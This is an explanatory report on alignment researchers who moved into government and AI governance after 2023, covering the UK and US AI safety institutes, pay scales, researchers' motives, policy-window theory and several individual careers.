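# Alignment researchers who moved into government and AI governance after 2023

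## Who moved, and what was there to join?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the British and American governments were trying to hire people who understood how the most advanced AI systems work and how they go wrong. Perhaps only 400 people in the world then worked full time on AI safety, most of them as researchers at a small number of companies, universities and nonprofits. Over the following years, some of those researchers left or paused technical work and took jobs in new government institutes, executive offices, legislatures and policy organisations.

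### The work they came from

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* profiles a researcher who ran alignment teams at two leading AI companies before joining the British government, and quotes his shorter definition, "making the machines do what we want". This is harder than it sounds because a modern AI model's aims aren't programmed line by line. The model learns its behaviour from vast amounts of text and then from feedback, which can reward the wrong thing.

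In the best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), a US government biography, credits Christiano with pioneering work on the method at OpenAI. The method relies on people recognising a good answer when they see one, which gets harder as models take on work that people cannot easily check. Irving is best known for proposing "debate" to address this problem. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them, in the hope that spotting the flaw in an argument takes less expertise than finding the answer unaided.

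Technical AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, the study of safeguards, and "control", which the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, describes as overseeing AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". People in the field disagree about what counts as technical AI safety. *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a report on what employers want, limits the term to research on the current kind of AI system. One reader objected that pure mathematics is among the most technical kinds of work, even when it involves no experiments.

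AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how AI is built and used. Much of it needs no programming, but some does. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*), Ryan Kidd described "technical governance" as work on compliance protocols, testing standards and ways to enforce them. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a large fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

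A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model a series of hacking exercises and record how far it gets, or try to persuade it to do things it normally refuses to do. *Techies Wanted*, a guide that urges scientists and engineers to consider policy work, explains that governments care about evaluations because they need some way of telling which models are dangerous before they can apply a rule aimed at them. Evaluations are therefore the part of technical safety that carries over most directly into a government job.

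"Timelines" are a person's beliefs about how soon AI will match or exceed human experts at most work. They affect career choices, since a research programme that needs fifteen years is less appealing to someone who expects to have five. In the January 2026 interview, Kidd drew on public forecasting sites for a central estimate of 2033 for human-level AI, and put the chance that it arrives by 2028 at about 20%.

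### The institutions that created the jobs

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- June 2023: Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in Whitehall to chair a new British AI taskforce. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* put the investment at £100 million and described the aim as doing, inside government, the kinds of safety research that only companies could then do.
- October 2023: US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among much else, it told federal agencies to create "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities".
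- November 2023: Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 28 countries behind the declaration signed there, the United States and China among them. Nine AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), and the US government announced an institute of its own (US AISI) inside NIST, the federal standards agency.
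- April 2024: NIST listed Christiano as the US institute's head of AI safety.
- May 2024: Governments and companies met again in Seoul, where companies signed a set of safety commitments. Irving had advised on the technical wording within days of starting at UK AISI, according to Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026).

The testing agreement at Bletchley probably affected hiring more than the declaration did. Once companies had agreed to government tests, governments needed people who could design and run them. By February 2024, according to Hogarth, UK AISI had begun testing models before release. Its testers examined whether models made chemical, biological or cyber attacks easier, how they affected people and society, whether they could act autonomously in dangerous ways, and whether their safeguards held. The American order created a similar but less defined need, because somebody with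 technical knowledge had to decide what went into the guidelines and best practices it called for. *Techies Wanted* complained that the order left their contents open.

In June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. Eleven months later, the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported over 30 technical researchers.

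UK AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping its initials, according to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was called CAISSI by November 2026. DSIT no longer exists. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes how a reorganisation in July 2026 left the new AI minister's post split between the Cabinet Office and a business department.

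There were also openings outside government institutes. *Techies Wanted* lists congressional staff posts, traditional think tanks and specialist AI policy groups as options for the same people, and some researchers took such jobs.

### Who counts as a mover

"Mover" here means a person who did technical AI safety research and then took a government or governance role. Without the research requirement, every official with "AI" in their job title would qualify, and it would be impossible to ask what technical research lost when people moved.

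Irving and Christiano clearly count as alignment researchers who moved into government. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He then became a research director at UK AISI. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical alignment research, before going to the US institute.

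Nitarshan Rajkumar is a borderline case. Rajkumar paused a Cambridge PhD to join DSIT in April 2023 and was its only frontier AI researcher. The Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* describes a student trying to understand by experiment how deep learning works, whose earlier projects included measuring what large language models can do. This is not alignment research in the strict sense, but measuring capabilities is central to evaluation work, and one of Rajkumar's two supervisors, David Krueger, led a research group on deep learning and alignment. Rajkumar therefore belongs among the movers as a technical safety researcher, though one whose career had barely begun.

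Jade Leung falls just outside the group of alignment researchers who moved into government. Leung quit OpenAI in October 2023 to become UK AISI's chief technology officer, taking a large pay cut, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. Leung had led OpenAI's governance team, so the move was not a departure from technical research. However, the new title sounds technical, and Hogarth introduced Leung as a "safety protocols pioneer". Someone who counts safety protocols as technical work could reasonably include Leung.

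Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, came from a policy centre at Georgetown University. Markus Anderljung was a governance researcher seconded to the UK Cabinet Office to advise on AI regulation, according to the CNAS biography *Markus Anderljung*. Neither moved from alignment research, but people like them often worked beside those who did and sometimes held more senior posts.

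A person can pass the test and still do research. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls thinking that the move meant setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He now calls that "a bad take", because he found far more room for independent research than he had assumed from inside a company. A government post at UK AISI can be a research post, which makes movers harder to count.

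### How many people moved

Nobody has counted the alignment researchers who moved into government and AI governance after 2023. There were probably dozens by mid-2024 and no more than the low hundreds by late 2025, but this estimate is inferred from rough headcounts at the organizations that hired them.

The size of the whole field is a little better known. It grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022, roughly 300 of them technical, to about 1,100 by September 2025, with about 600 in technical safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. These totals are based on a list of known organisations and estimates of each one's staff. They leave out many people who do safety research in university departments or companies that do not use the term "AI safety", and they cover few Chinese groups. They also include all the staff of some broad institutes that work only partly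 on AI safety. The non-technical workforce grew much faster than the technical one. Researchers moving over from technical work could explain this, as could new arrivals from law, politics and campaigning.

On the same tally, UK AISI, its American counterpart and the European Commission's AI Office together had about 135 people, or 12% of the field. That includes staff of every background, so the share who had once been technical safety researchers must be smaller. The tally may also be too low, since it lists 50 technical staff at UK AISI, while the institute itself reports more than 100. Many of those will be engineers and scientists who had never worked on AI safety before.

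Training programmes survey their former fellows, but these surveys have not yet produced a usable figure for the share working in government. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. The write-up gives no figure for government, though at least one respondent worked there, since they wanted to "continue to work on AI policy in the US government". The survey's categories can also obscure government work, because an alumnus testing models at UK AISI could correctly have ticked "alignment/control".

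A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, did record government as a type of employer. It drew 123 replies, and MATS (2026) warns that the alumni who answered were disproportionately engaged and successful. The written findings focus on AI safety organisations and frontier companies, and report that 94% of the most recent group of fellows were at an AI safety organisation and 100% were at a frontier company. Either the categories overlap almost completely or there was a coding error, so a government share from the same data would need checking before anyone relied on it.

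The largest dataset, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers more programmes in less detail. Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, a governance research centre. About 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The rest of that group, fewer than 260 people, worked at companies, universities and governments combined, which gives a loose upper limit on the number in government. Clay used AI tools and quick personal judgement to decide who was still in the field, and advises treating the results as directional. Several of the programmes also train policy people, so even an exact count of alumni in government would include some who hadn't moved from alignment research.

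Interest in government work is easier to document than moves into it. Ryan Kidd wrote in an undated forum comment, collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at an AI safety institute and that "several" were already at the British one. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026. The gap between 87% and "several" may reflect how few such jobs existed, or how easy it is to express interest.

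Better surveys would help, but they would still miss some people who come and go between counts. Krueger, the Cambridge alignment researcher, spent six months helping to set up the British taskforce and was back in academia by early 2024, so a survey a year later would have recorded him only as a professor. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Nitarshan Rajkumar* now lists him as a PhD candidate again and as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Although his career is well documented, the length of his government service is unclear. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports two years, while an April 2023 start gives sixteen months. The article mentions work for a predecessor department, which may explain the difference.

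Other moves are barely documented in public. Manifund's *Stipend to enable a US PhD student to move to the UK* is a funding page for a doctoral student, identified only as "J", whose work DSIT had already cited in papers for the Bletchley summit. The department had offered the student a temporary post, and donors gave $13,000 towards moving costs.

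## Why did alignment researchers want to work in government?

Moving usually meant a pay cut. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some called the job a "tour of duty". Researchers who moved and their advisers have mostly given five reasons: safety research was making slow progress, AI might become extremely capable within a few years, governments had suddenly become willing to act, few senior technical people worked near policy, and safety work inside a company could also help that company build stronger AI sooner.

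Irving's 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI* is the fullest account. UK AISI published it on its website, and it ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, so its praise for the workplace is not fully reliable. Its reasoning about research is easier to trust because Irving was criticising his own field's progress.

### Slow research and competitive pressure

In the essay, Irving still expected good technical solutions to exist, provided researchers had enough time to find them. After ten years in AI, he was worried about the pace. Every existing approach to safety, including his own proposal of debate, still had to pass conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it. Researchers had known about many of these problems for years but had made little progress.

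Safety methods may need more time than AI developers will leave for them. A single company cannot easily create that extra time by slowing down, because its competitors would carry on. Irving thought most people at the companies meant well but faced constant market pressure to put speed ahead of caution. He told TIME that "in the absence of sufficient progress, I need to work on coordination instead".

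Coordination means getting rival companies, and eventually rival countries, to take the same precautions, so that no one falls behind by being careful. Governments can make rules that bind every company, but they need someone to tell them which risks still lack solutions. At UK AISI, Irving therefore aimed to inform governments about the risks and the ways to reduce them, and to improve society's ability to make these decisions together.

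Slow progress could equally be a reason to put more people into research. The argument for government works only if an extra adviser would improve official decisions by more than an extra researcher would speed up the science. Irving believed this, mainly because so few people were advising governments.

Irving also disliked that safety work at companies speeds up AI development as well as making AI safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, also made models much better products. He thought the safety benefits outweighed the acceleration in many cases, but he found these arguments "uneasy to live in day to day" and described the move to government as a personal relief.

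That is a milder claim than saying company safety research does harm. A government post also does not remove the problem entirely. UK AISI's testers try to break the safeguards on new models and report their findings to the developers. Xander Davies, who leads one of these teams, told The New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". A company with better safeguards can release a stronger model with more confidence. Still, fixing a safeguard probably does less to advance AI than inventing a new training method.

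In 2024, after several people had left OpenAI, Akash Wasil, who worked on AI governance, urged AI company staff to think seriously about quitting for government or policy work, especially those on teams that handle a company's own governance. Wasil argued that company leaders had already thought hard about advanced AI, so one more internal advocate would change few minds, and competition would override much of what that advocate achieved. Governments had not yet decided what to do, so someone who could explain a specific threat to national security officials might have real influence.

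Wasil proposed that all company governance staff, and many technical researchers, should spend at least two hours writing or thinking about their alternatives. Wasil thought anyone unsure whether their current work made a big difference should probably leave, but accepted that some company jobs might be very valuable and did not want everyone to go. The argument for leaving is less persuasive for a researcher halfway through a promising experiment that only a company's models can support.

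### The policy window

Wasil's belief that governments were still undecided is an informal version of an older idea in political science. In a 1984 book about how issues reach the top of the US federal government's agenda, John Kingdon argued that noticing problems, working out solutions and making political choices run separately and can happen in any order. In the more common picture, politicians notice a problem, officials work out possible solutions, and the politicians choose the best one. Kingdon borrowed from a 1972 model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that in this model, problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably.

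Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe Kingdon's three "streams":

- In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another, often after a dramatic event.
- In the policy stream, specialists slowly rework ideas until they look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians.
- In the politics stream, elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood give leaders a motive to act, or take it away.

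A policy window opens when all three come together. Most close before anyone uses them. Attention shifts much faster than specialists can develop a workable solution, so the solution usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He called the most effective of them policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define them as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda.

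Britain in 2023 fits this account well. ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and later recalled that the pace of development was surprising "even to them". Sunak had a motive and the power to act. Researchers at companies and nonprofits were already testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the government could adopt their tests if it could hire people to run them.

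In Britain, one party can control both Parliament and the government, which probably made Kingdon's "policy window" easier to use there than in the United States. Sunak could set up a new body within months, while the Biden administration relied on an executive order that a later president could revoke.

*How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, noted that the attention after ChatGPT was potentially creating opportunities for policy. Its later guide, *AI policy in the US government*, argues for taking a government job early because such opportunities come and go quickly, and people already in government can act when one arises. The later guide also suggests that carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of it.

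US export controls on AI chips show how technical knowledge can matter at that stage. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, the October 2022 rules restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. The government had the political will to restrict these chips, but the rules didn't work as intended.

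The weakness of the window idea is that almost anyone can declare one open. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later surveys of the framework. Only 334 applied it, and critics complain that researchers who apply it define its main terms differently. AI career advice has a similar problem. In 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote of a window to influence AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, before laws and norms were settled. In May 2026, Irving wrote that it was an especially good time to work in government. If each of several years has been the right moment, there may be less hurry than the word "window" implies.

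Irving's experience suggests that there was more than one window for useful government action. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that the room for such action seemed to shrink after he wrote his first essay, and then "expanded enormously". By May 2026, the Trump administration was considering formal reviews of new models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Anyone who had waited for clear signs of a new window would have been applying for jobs while people already in government were acting on it.

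### What short timelines change

People who expect human-level AI soon have reason to take a useful post now, with the skills they already have. Someone who expects it in fifteen years can spend six of them on a PhD and have nine left to use it, but someone who expects it in five would not finish the degree in time. A slow climb through the civil service could also take too long.

Jade Leung of UK AISI told The New York Times that the speed of the technology relative to institutions such as governments kept her up at night. In June 2026, Irving told Tom Reed that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in roughly two to three years, though he allowed that it could take ten or twenty (Reed, 2026). Reed had worked on pre-release testing at UK AISI before becoming a podcast host at 80,000 Hours.

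Expectations like these also affect how researchers spend their time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety researchers who are reluctant to write papers because they think human-level AI is getting close.

The new institutes hired researchers such as Irving and Christiano directly into senior posts, which suited people who didn't want to wait. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. Some American posts also require a security clearance, which can take many months.

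But very short timelines can also be a reason to stay at a company. If the most important decisions are two years away, company staff will make many of them, and a researcher who applies to government may spend much of that time waiting to start. Early in 2026, one person who had worked on governance thought good US policy seemed unachievable at speed under the administration at the time, and that it seemed better to accelerate safety work in the companies and the organisations around them.

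Researchers' reasons for joining government depend heavily on the country and the institution. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. UK AISI published test results for the model six days later. Few government bodies could have done that, so a researcher who wanted to act quickly had a much better reason to join UK AISI than most other parts of government.

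Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi in May 2026 that AI systems might automate AI research within a few years, and sketched three timelines for people to consider. A government job that makes sense on all three is a safer choice than one that is worthwhile only if AI arrives very soon.

### How much is one more person worth?

Irving's main argument for moving was that technical work near policy had even fewer people than the rest of AI safety, and that the shortage was worst among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice before deciding, and all but one thought UK AISI was the better choice. He also asked the institute what he would work on if its evaluations were already covered. When someone there asked what he thought, he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard and concluded that there was "a ton of work to do".

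Economists would call this an argument about marginal value, because it depends on how much difference one more person makes rather than on how important the whole field is.

This illustration uses invented weights and a hypothetical policy headcount. Suppose the value of a field with N people is w × ln(N), where w is the field's importance and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the workforce then adds the same amount of value, so going from 10 people to 20 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. One extra person adds about w/N.

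Suppose 600 people work in technical safety research, close to the estimate for September 2025, and 30 technical people work near policy. If both fields have the same importance, w, an extra researcher adds w/600 and an extra person near policy adds w/30, which is 20 times as much.

The model would be more realistic if it multiplied that result by three other numbers: the importance of policy work relative to research, how good the person would be at policy work compared with research, and the share of their usefulness they would keep after losing access to a company's models.

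| Assumption | Calculation | Value of the policy post relative to the research post |
|---|---|---|
| Equal importance, equal fit, no loss of access | 600 ÷ 30 | 20 |
| Research is four times as important | 20 × ¼ | 5 |
| The person is also five times better at research | 5 × ⅕ | 1 |
| Losing model access also halves their usefulness | 1 × ½ | 0.5 |
| As in the top row, but 100 people already work near policy | 600 ÷ 100 | 6 |

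None of these adjustments is extreme, and together they turn a twentyfold advantage for moving into government into a reason not to move. Personal fit could easily make a large difference. 80,000 Hours warns that many policy jobs depend as much on political and bureaucratic skill as on technical knowledge, and that some involve more talking and writing about technology than building it. Such jobs would probably be a poor fit for a theorist who hates meetings, even a brilliant one.

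Losing access to a company's models hinders some kinds of research more than others. Some experiments require training a model at full scale or inspecting the inner workings of the newest one, and these are hard to do outside a company. UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics. Those employees would lose much less by moving to government.

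The bottom row matters most for anyone deciding today. The advantage of joining a neglected field shrinks as more people join it. UK AISI alone now reports more than 100 technical staff, so someone who read Irving's essay in 2024 and applied two years later would find the field much less neglected. Few of those staff may be senior alignment researchers, though, so his narrower claim about senior people could still hold.

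The logarithm is a guess. It implies that the first few people in a field are extremely valuable, but a lone adviser with no team and no access to ministers may achieve almost nothing. The model is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but it isn't enough to show that a particular government job is worth twenty research jobs.

It also leaves out what happens to the old job. Irving told Reed that researchers tend to see themselves as the only person who can pursue their agenda, and his advice was to "blur your self-image a bit". If they left, the company would probably pick up some of their work. That is more plausible for a researcher on a large team than for one with a rare specialism. UK AISI cannot match company pay, so it may have more trouble than a company would in finding someone else when a senior researcher turns it down.

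### Reasons to stay in research

If policy is very unlikely to stop advanced AI permanently, safety ultimately depends on knowing how to build it well, so someone still has to solve alignment. Some policy sceptics also thought that companies would adopt a solution without being forced to. They argued that researchers with a real solution could give it to the leading companies along with convincing evidence that it prevents disaster, and the companies would use it because their staff do not want to die either. People often associate this view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian alignment nonprofit that has since turned towards policy itself.

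The disagreement is largely about how much capability or time developers will have to give up for safety. If a safe method makes a model weaker or delays its release, a company in a close race may not adopt it, and a government in a military crisis may not either. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since some safety measures were adopted decades after they became available. Alignment would also not stop a person from deliberately using an obedient AI system to cause harm. So both technical and policy work are needed, which is roughly Irving's position. He wrote in 2024 that it would be bad if every technical safety researcher worked near policy, and argued only that more of them should.

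Governments may also want technical people less than career advisers suggest. In March 2024, 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* told readers they might underrate what they could contribute. Experts in Washington had told the organisation that employers sought out even modest credentials, such as a computer science degree. Some people who have considered governance careers think this demand is overrated. A formal degree can help, but a few months of studying alignment alone might look like an odd gap on a CV. Officials can also consult an expert without hiring one, though they need some understanding of the subject to know whom to trust.

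The evidence for high demand is mostly expert opinion rather than counts of vacancies and applicants. Even if the advice is right, it gives leading alignment researchers less reason to move than it seems to, because 80,000 Hours says that explaining technical ideas clearly often matters more than being at the frontier of research. If so, a recent graduate could do many of these jobs, and the work wouldn't use an experienced alignment researcher's rarest skills. But few people could have led Irving's early work at UK AISI, much of which was on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

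Departures might also make the companies worse. One person who replied to Wasil described this as "evaporative cooling", in which the people who care most about safety leave and those who remain care less on average. Wasil agreed that a mass departure would be worrying, but expected higher pay, faster work and less bureaucracy to keep more safety-minded people at companies than was ideal. Wasil thought the case for staying was stronger at OpenAI than at Anthropic or DeepMind, because OpenAI had just lost several safety-minded people.

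Government work can also do accidental harm, and 80,000 Hours rates this risk as higher than in most other governance careers. An official might tie AI safety to one political party, or give the public the impression that someone has the risks under control. The w/N model cannot represent this harm because every extra person in it has a positive effect.

### What Irving thought two years later

Irving had believed that most of the safety work he would have wanted to do belonged in AI companies, where researchers had better access to large models. By May 2026, when he was about to leave UK AISI for family reasons and start an alignment nonprofit, he thought this was true only of a certain slice of research. In his view, people inside companies easily come to see that slice as the important one. In *Reflections on AISI*, he attributes this to comparative advantage, cultural preferences and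 "a dose of groupthink".

This suggests that researchers lose less by leaving a company, because they can still do valuable work without model access. It does not, by itself, favour government over an independent nonprofit. Irving acknowledges that some of UK AISI's work was good because the institute was part of the government, and some because it was an independent research organisation full of talented people.

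He now argues for working in government because it offers access that outsiders cannot easily get. He told Reed that UK AISI had put him close to national security agencies, policymaking and other governments. Some aspects of AI risk are hard to judge without help from security officials. Foreign governments were also more willing to listen to another government. When UK AISI presented its own findings together with research from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, officials abroad took more notice than they would have if those groups had approached them alone.

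Irving's work shifted in a similar way. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases and 20% on everything else. By the end, he spent 20% on alignment and the rest on work across most of the institute's research teams. He was useful to the government more for knowing a good deal about many research agendas than for his work on any one, and he now tells researchers at companies that they can offer the same kind of knowledge.

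In 2024, Irving wrote that more technical people should work near policy. He was blunter in 2026, when Reed asked whether safety researchers at AI companies were wrong to be there rather than in government. He said that on the margin they were, and that many of them should leave and join governments, though he thought it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He also presents nonprofits as a good alternative, and his own next job was at one.

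## How did Britain and the EU hire researchers, and did they stay?

Britain's AI institute grew from one frontier AI researcher to more than 100 technical staff in about three years. It had the prime minister's backing, a pay supplement that roughly doubled civil service salaries, and contracts that let people keep a university post or return to an old employer. Several of its best-known researchers left or cut back after two or three years, and none of those traced here went to an AI company. The institute does not publish turnover figures, so it is hard to tell how typical these researchers were. The EU hired mostly its own citizens on its ordinary pay scale, but gave its AI Office legal powers that the British institute lacks.

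### From one researcher to over a hundred

Hogarth measured the taskforce's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. In June 2023 the total was three years, all of them Rajkumar's.

| Date | Research team |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher, with 3 years of experience |
| September 2023 | Over 50 years of combined experience |
| October 2023 | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers, with 168 years |
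| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers |
| Mid-2026 | Over 100 technical staff |

Within 11 weeks of Hogarth's arrival, the Frontier AI Taskforce had assembled a research team with 50 years of combined experience (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Its first recruits came from Microsoft, DeepMind and elsewhere, including three safety research organisations, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. At least some had therefore moved from safety research into government. Hogarth (2023) reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the team's combined experience had tripled by the end of October.

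Years of experience is an odd measure, because one veteran counts for as much as several recent graduates, but it gives some idea of who joined. If the 168 years in February 2024 belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged just over seven years each, though a few professors could have raised the average. The team added about 100 years of experience in the seven weeks before the Bletchley summit and only 18 in the three months after it, when two senior recruits were leaving. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) gave a headcount instead.

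The most recent figures for the AI Security Institute's staff differ. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, while The New York Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of an institute official, describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff". The newspaper's figure probably covers only technical staff, since the institute also employs policy, operations and strategy teams.

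### What the institute could offer

Hogarth said the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Companies offered prestige, the chance to learn from the best people in the field, and more money. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023).

Recruits needed a sense of mission, but they also needed to get laptops and approvals without waiting a year. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the small new team had unusual access to people who could settle disputes. Downing Street also released one of Sunak's senior officials, Ollie Ilott, to become the taskforce's director. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, so he had experience building teams quickly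 in Whitehall.

The taskforce still had to follow most of the government's rules. The department's top civil servant answered for its spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and recruits had to follow the normal policies on conflicts of interest and on jobs after government. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, a decision he later described as "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the time he made that remark it could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times.

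Researchers also needed models to test, and in June 2023 several large AI companies promised the government early and deeper access to theirs. The taskforce was still working out the arrangements with them at the end of October, but testing before release had begun by February 2024. The access is voluntary, and accounts of how far it goes differ. UK AISI describes "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, whereas The New York Times reported that the companies withhold information about training. Both could be true if companies discuss their general approach but withhold the details.

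Some safety research also takes a lot of computing power, particularly interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. The taskforce first relied on Downing Street's data science team for this. It then helped the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. By 2026, UK AISI had priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Hogarth aimed to give government researchers the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. That was ambitious, but recruits from universities may well have had more computing power after they moved.

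The institute also made it possible to join without giving up another career:

- Academics could work part time. Yarin Gal became a research director in 2023 and remained an associate professor at Oxford.
- Other organisations could lend people. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had founded.
- Jobs could be temporary. An AI Safety Institute advert from April 2024 offered a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. The advert labelled the contract "not fair and open", a civil service term for a post filled outside the usual open competition.
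- Outside experts could advise or work as partners. Paul Christiano joined the British advisory board in 2023, before taking his American government post, and the institute had more than 20 partner organisations by February 2024.

Nationality was less of an obstacle at the AI Security Institute than in many government jobs that involve national security. The institute opens its technical roles to people of almost any nationality and sponsors visas, although recruits need security vetting and other roles have stricter rules. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people there.

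### How much did it pay?

UK AISI raised pay by adding a "technical talent allowance" to ordinary civil service salaries. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advert for a job at the institute, sets out the whole scale:

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
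| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance roughly doubles the base salary at every level. The pension is generous too, but the AI Security Institute calculates its 28.97% contribution on base pay alone. At the top of the scale, the contribution is about £19,900 a year, instead of the £42,000 it would be on the full package.

The top of the scale is about $195,000. A "multimillion-dollar" company package is worth at least $2 million, more than ten times as much. The gap may also have grown. The April 2024 advert offered £105,000 to £135,000, the same range that levels 5 and 6 cover now, and if those bands have not changed since then, inflation has reduced their value.

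The pay gap affects some researchers more than others. A salary of £85,000 is a large raise for a doctoral student, and someone who has already earned several years of company pay can afford a cut. Mid-career researchers who have a mortgage and children but no savings from company shares are probably the hardest to recruit, and many of the people who could lead a research team are at that stage.

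### Four careers

**Nitarshan Rajkumar** was the first to arrive and the most junior researcher. Before his Cambridge PhD he had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and an AI researcher at Mila, an institute in Montreal. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, recruited him as a policy adviser in April 2023. By July he and Hogarth were hiring the taskforce's first researchers, and he also worked on the Bletchley summit and the public supercomputing programme. He announced his departure on 5 August 2024, a month after Donelan's party lost the general election to Labour. UKTN gives no reason for it. Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister at the summit, said few people deserved more credit for the government's progress in AI.

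Rajkumar had spent most of his time creating an institution rather than doing research in one. Someone with three years of experience could do that well if a minister trusted him, so this early move probably took little away from technical research compared with what it helped to build.

**Yarin Gal** stayed closest to his old job. OATML, the machine learning group he leads at Oxford, announced his government appointment in September 2023. He was still running the group in November 2026, and it had kept publishing on subjects from false statements by language models to landslide forecasting. Gal is a borderline case for this report because he is better described as a machine learning researcher with safety interests than as an alignment researcher.

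Gal's arrangement may also have helped recruitment. Xander Davies, who leads safeguard testing at UK AISI, is one of Gal's doctoral students, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. It's unclear whether Gal still works for the government. UK AISI listed him as a research director in May 2026, but its leadership summary a month later left him out.

**Jade Leung** took on more political work over time. She joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. In August 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, made her his AI adviser. She replaced Clifford, who had left for personal reasons. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would divide her time between Downing Street and the institute.

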